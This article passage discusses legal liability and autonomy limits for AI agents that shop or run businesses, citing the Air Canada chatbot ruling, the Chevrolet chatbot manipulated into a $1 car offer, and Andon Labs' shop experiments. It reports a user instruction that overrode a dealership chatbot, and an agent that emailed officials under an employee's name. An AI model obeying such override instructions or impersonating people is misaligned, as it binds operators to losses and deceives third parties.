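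They would also have to prove what happened. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes will depend on whose version of events the records support. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user, the retailer and the payment service.

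### When the agent promises too much

Customers can also hold a shop to what its agent told them. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline then refused the claim.

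In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02 ($650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees).

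The decision rested on *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that a business carelessly gave false information and a customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. If a shop's agent misled an honest customer about refunds, the customer could make much the same argument. Katherine Long couldn't, because she had forged the board papers herself.

The case doesn't settle how much an operator can protect itself with written terms, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Business Law Today cautions that the ruling wasn't a court decision, so it is better evidence of how a judge might reason than of what the law requires elsewhere.

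A more famous chatbot promise never went to court. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership took the chatbot down and didn't sell him the car.

The dealership couldn't have won just by showing that no employee saw the offer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other state have adopted, an automated system can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that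 develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

But these laws leave the ordinary defences in place. A court can release a party from a contract based on a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. In 2001, California's Supreme Court released a dealer from selling a Jaguar for $25,995 after a newspaper misprinted the $37,995 price. A buyer who had told the chatbot what to say would have had a much weaker claim to a $1 Tahoe than the Jaguar buyer had to the Jaguar.

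This protects a shop better against absurd losses than against ordinary ones. A customer who talks an agent into 25% off has made a good bargain, and courts don't normally undo a deal because the business used poor judgment. If the customer lied to get the discount, the shop could usually cancel the deal for misrepresentation, but no operator will sue over a discount on a bag of crisps. For small losses, then, the price floor protects the shop better than the legal remedy does.

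### How much autonomy to grant

Anthropic wrote after its second phase that guardrails should cover a wide range of unexpected behaviour without holding back a model's economic potential. It called this one of the industry's trickiest challenges. People who work on agents disagree about where to start.

OpenAI favours widening autonomy as results improve. It first offered its wallet to a limited group of users and required approval for every purchase, so that it could learn from their experience. It expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Wagman agrees that approval for each purchase shouldn't last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". Her argument also applies to agents that run shops, since an agent that needed approval for every sale wouldn't save anyone any work.

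A good record justifies more trust in small decisions than in large ones. As a rough statistical rule, an agent that has made 300 orders without a bad one could still get up to 1% of its orders wrong. On $80 orders, that is an average loss of at most 80 cents per order, which an operator may be willing to accept. On $10,000 contracts, the average loss could be as high as $100 per contract, and a single bad contract could close the shop.

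The rule also works only if an agent's past results predict its future ones. The agents in Anthropic's offices were making steady profits when the same model and supervisor gave away the newsroom's stock. Past results can also be a poor guide to a new model's behavior. Opus 4.8 sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than the model it replaced. An operator who widens an agent's limits should therefore be ready to narrow them again whenever the model or customers change.

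TechRepublic recommends human review of price changes, refund denials and contract language above set levels of risk or value. Wagman would also have users give their agents conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The case for these checks is that people have limited attention, and it does the most good where a mistake is permanent.

A business can also fail through many small, reversible decisions. Mona could have ordered buns again on any morning, and no single decision to skip them would have set off an alarm. Approvals probably would not have saved the café, but a weekly review of sales and of customers who left without buying might have. TechRepublic warns that human review only counts as oversight if it can change the outcome, so the reviewer needs the power to order more buns.

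Andon Labs would rather test full autonomy early. In an interview quoted by Observer, Petersson said that the company's vision is to automate every part of an organisation, and that the parts that don't work show how far away that future is. The best argument for testing early is that controls hide failures, because if a manager quietly corrects every order, nobody learns what the agent would have bought.

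That is a good reason for a research company to run a shop at a loss, but not for a shopkeeper who needs the income. Even Andon Labs held the lease and the employment contracts itself. Some people its agents deal with also never agreed to take part, such as the Stockholm officials whom Mona emailed under an employee's name. An operator could learn much of the same by having an agent propose every decision without carrying any out, then comparing its proposals with what a person did. This wouldn't show how customers respond to the agent's prices, or how long it resists when they argue, so some failures would still appear only when the agent runs a real shop.
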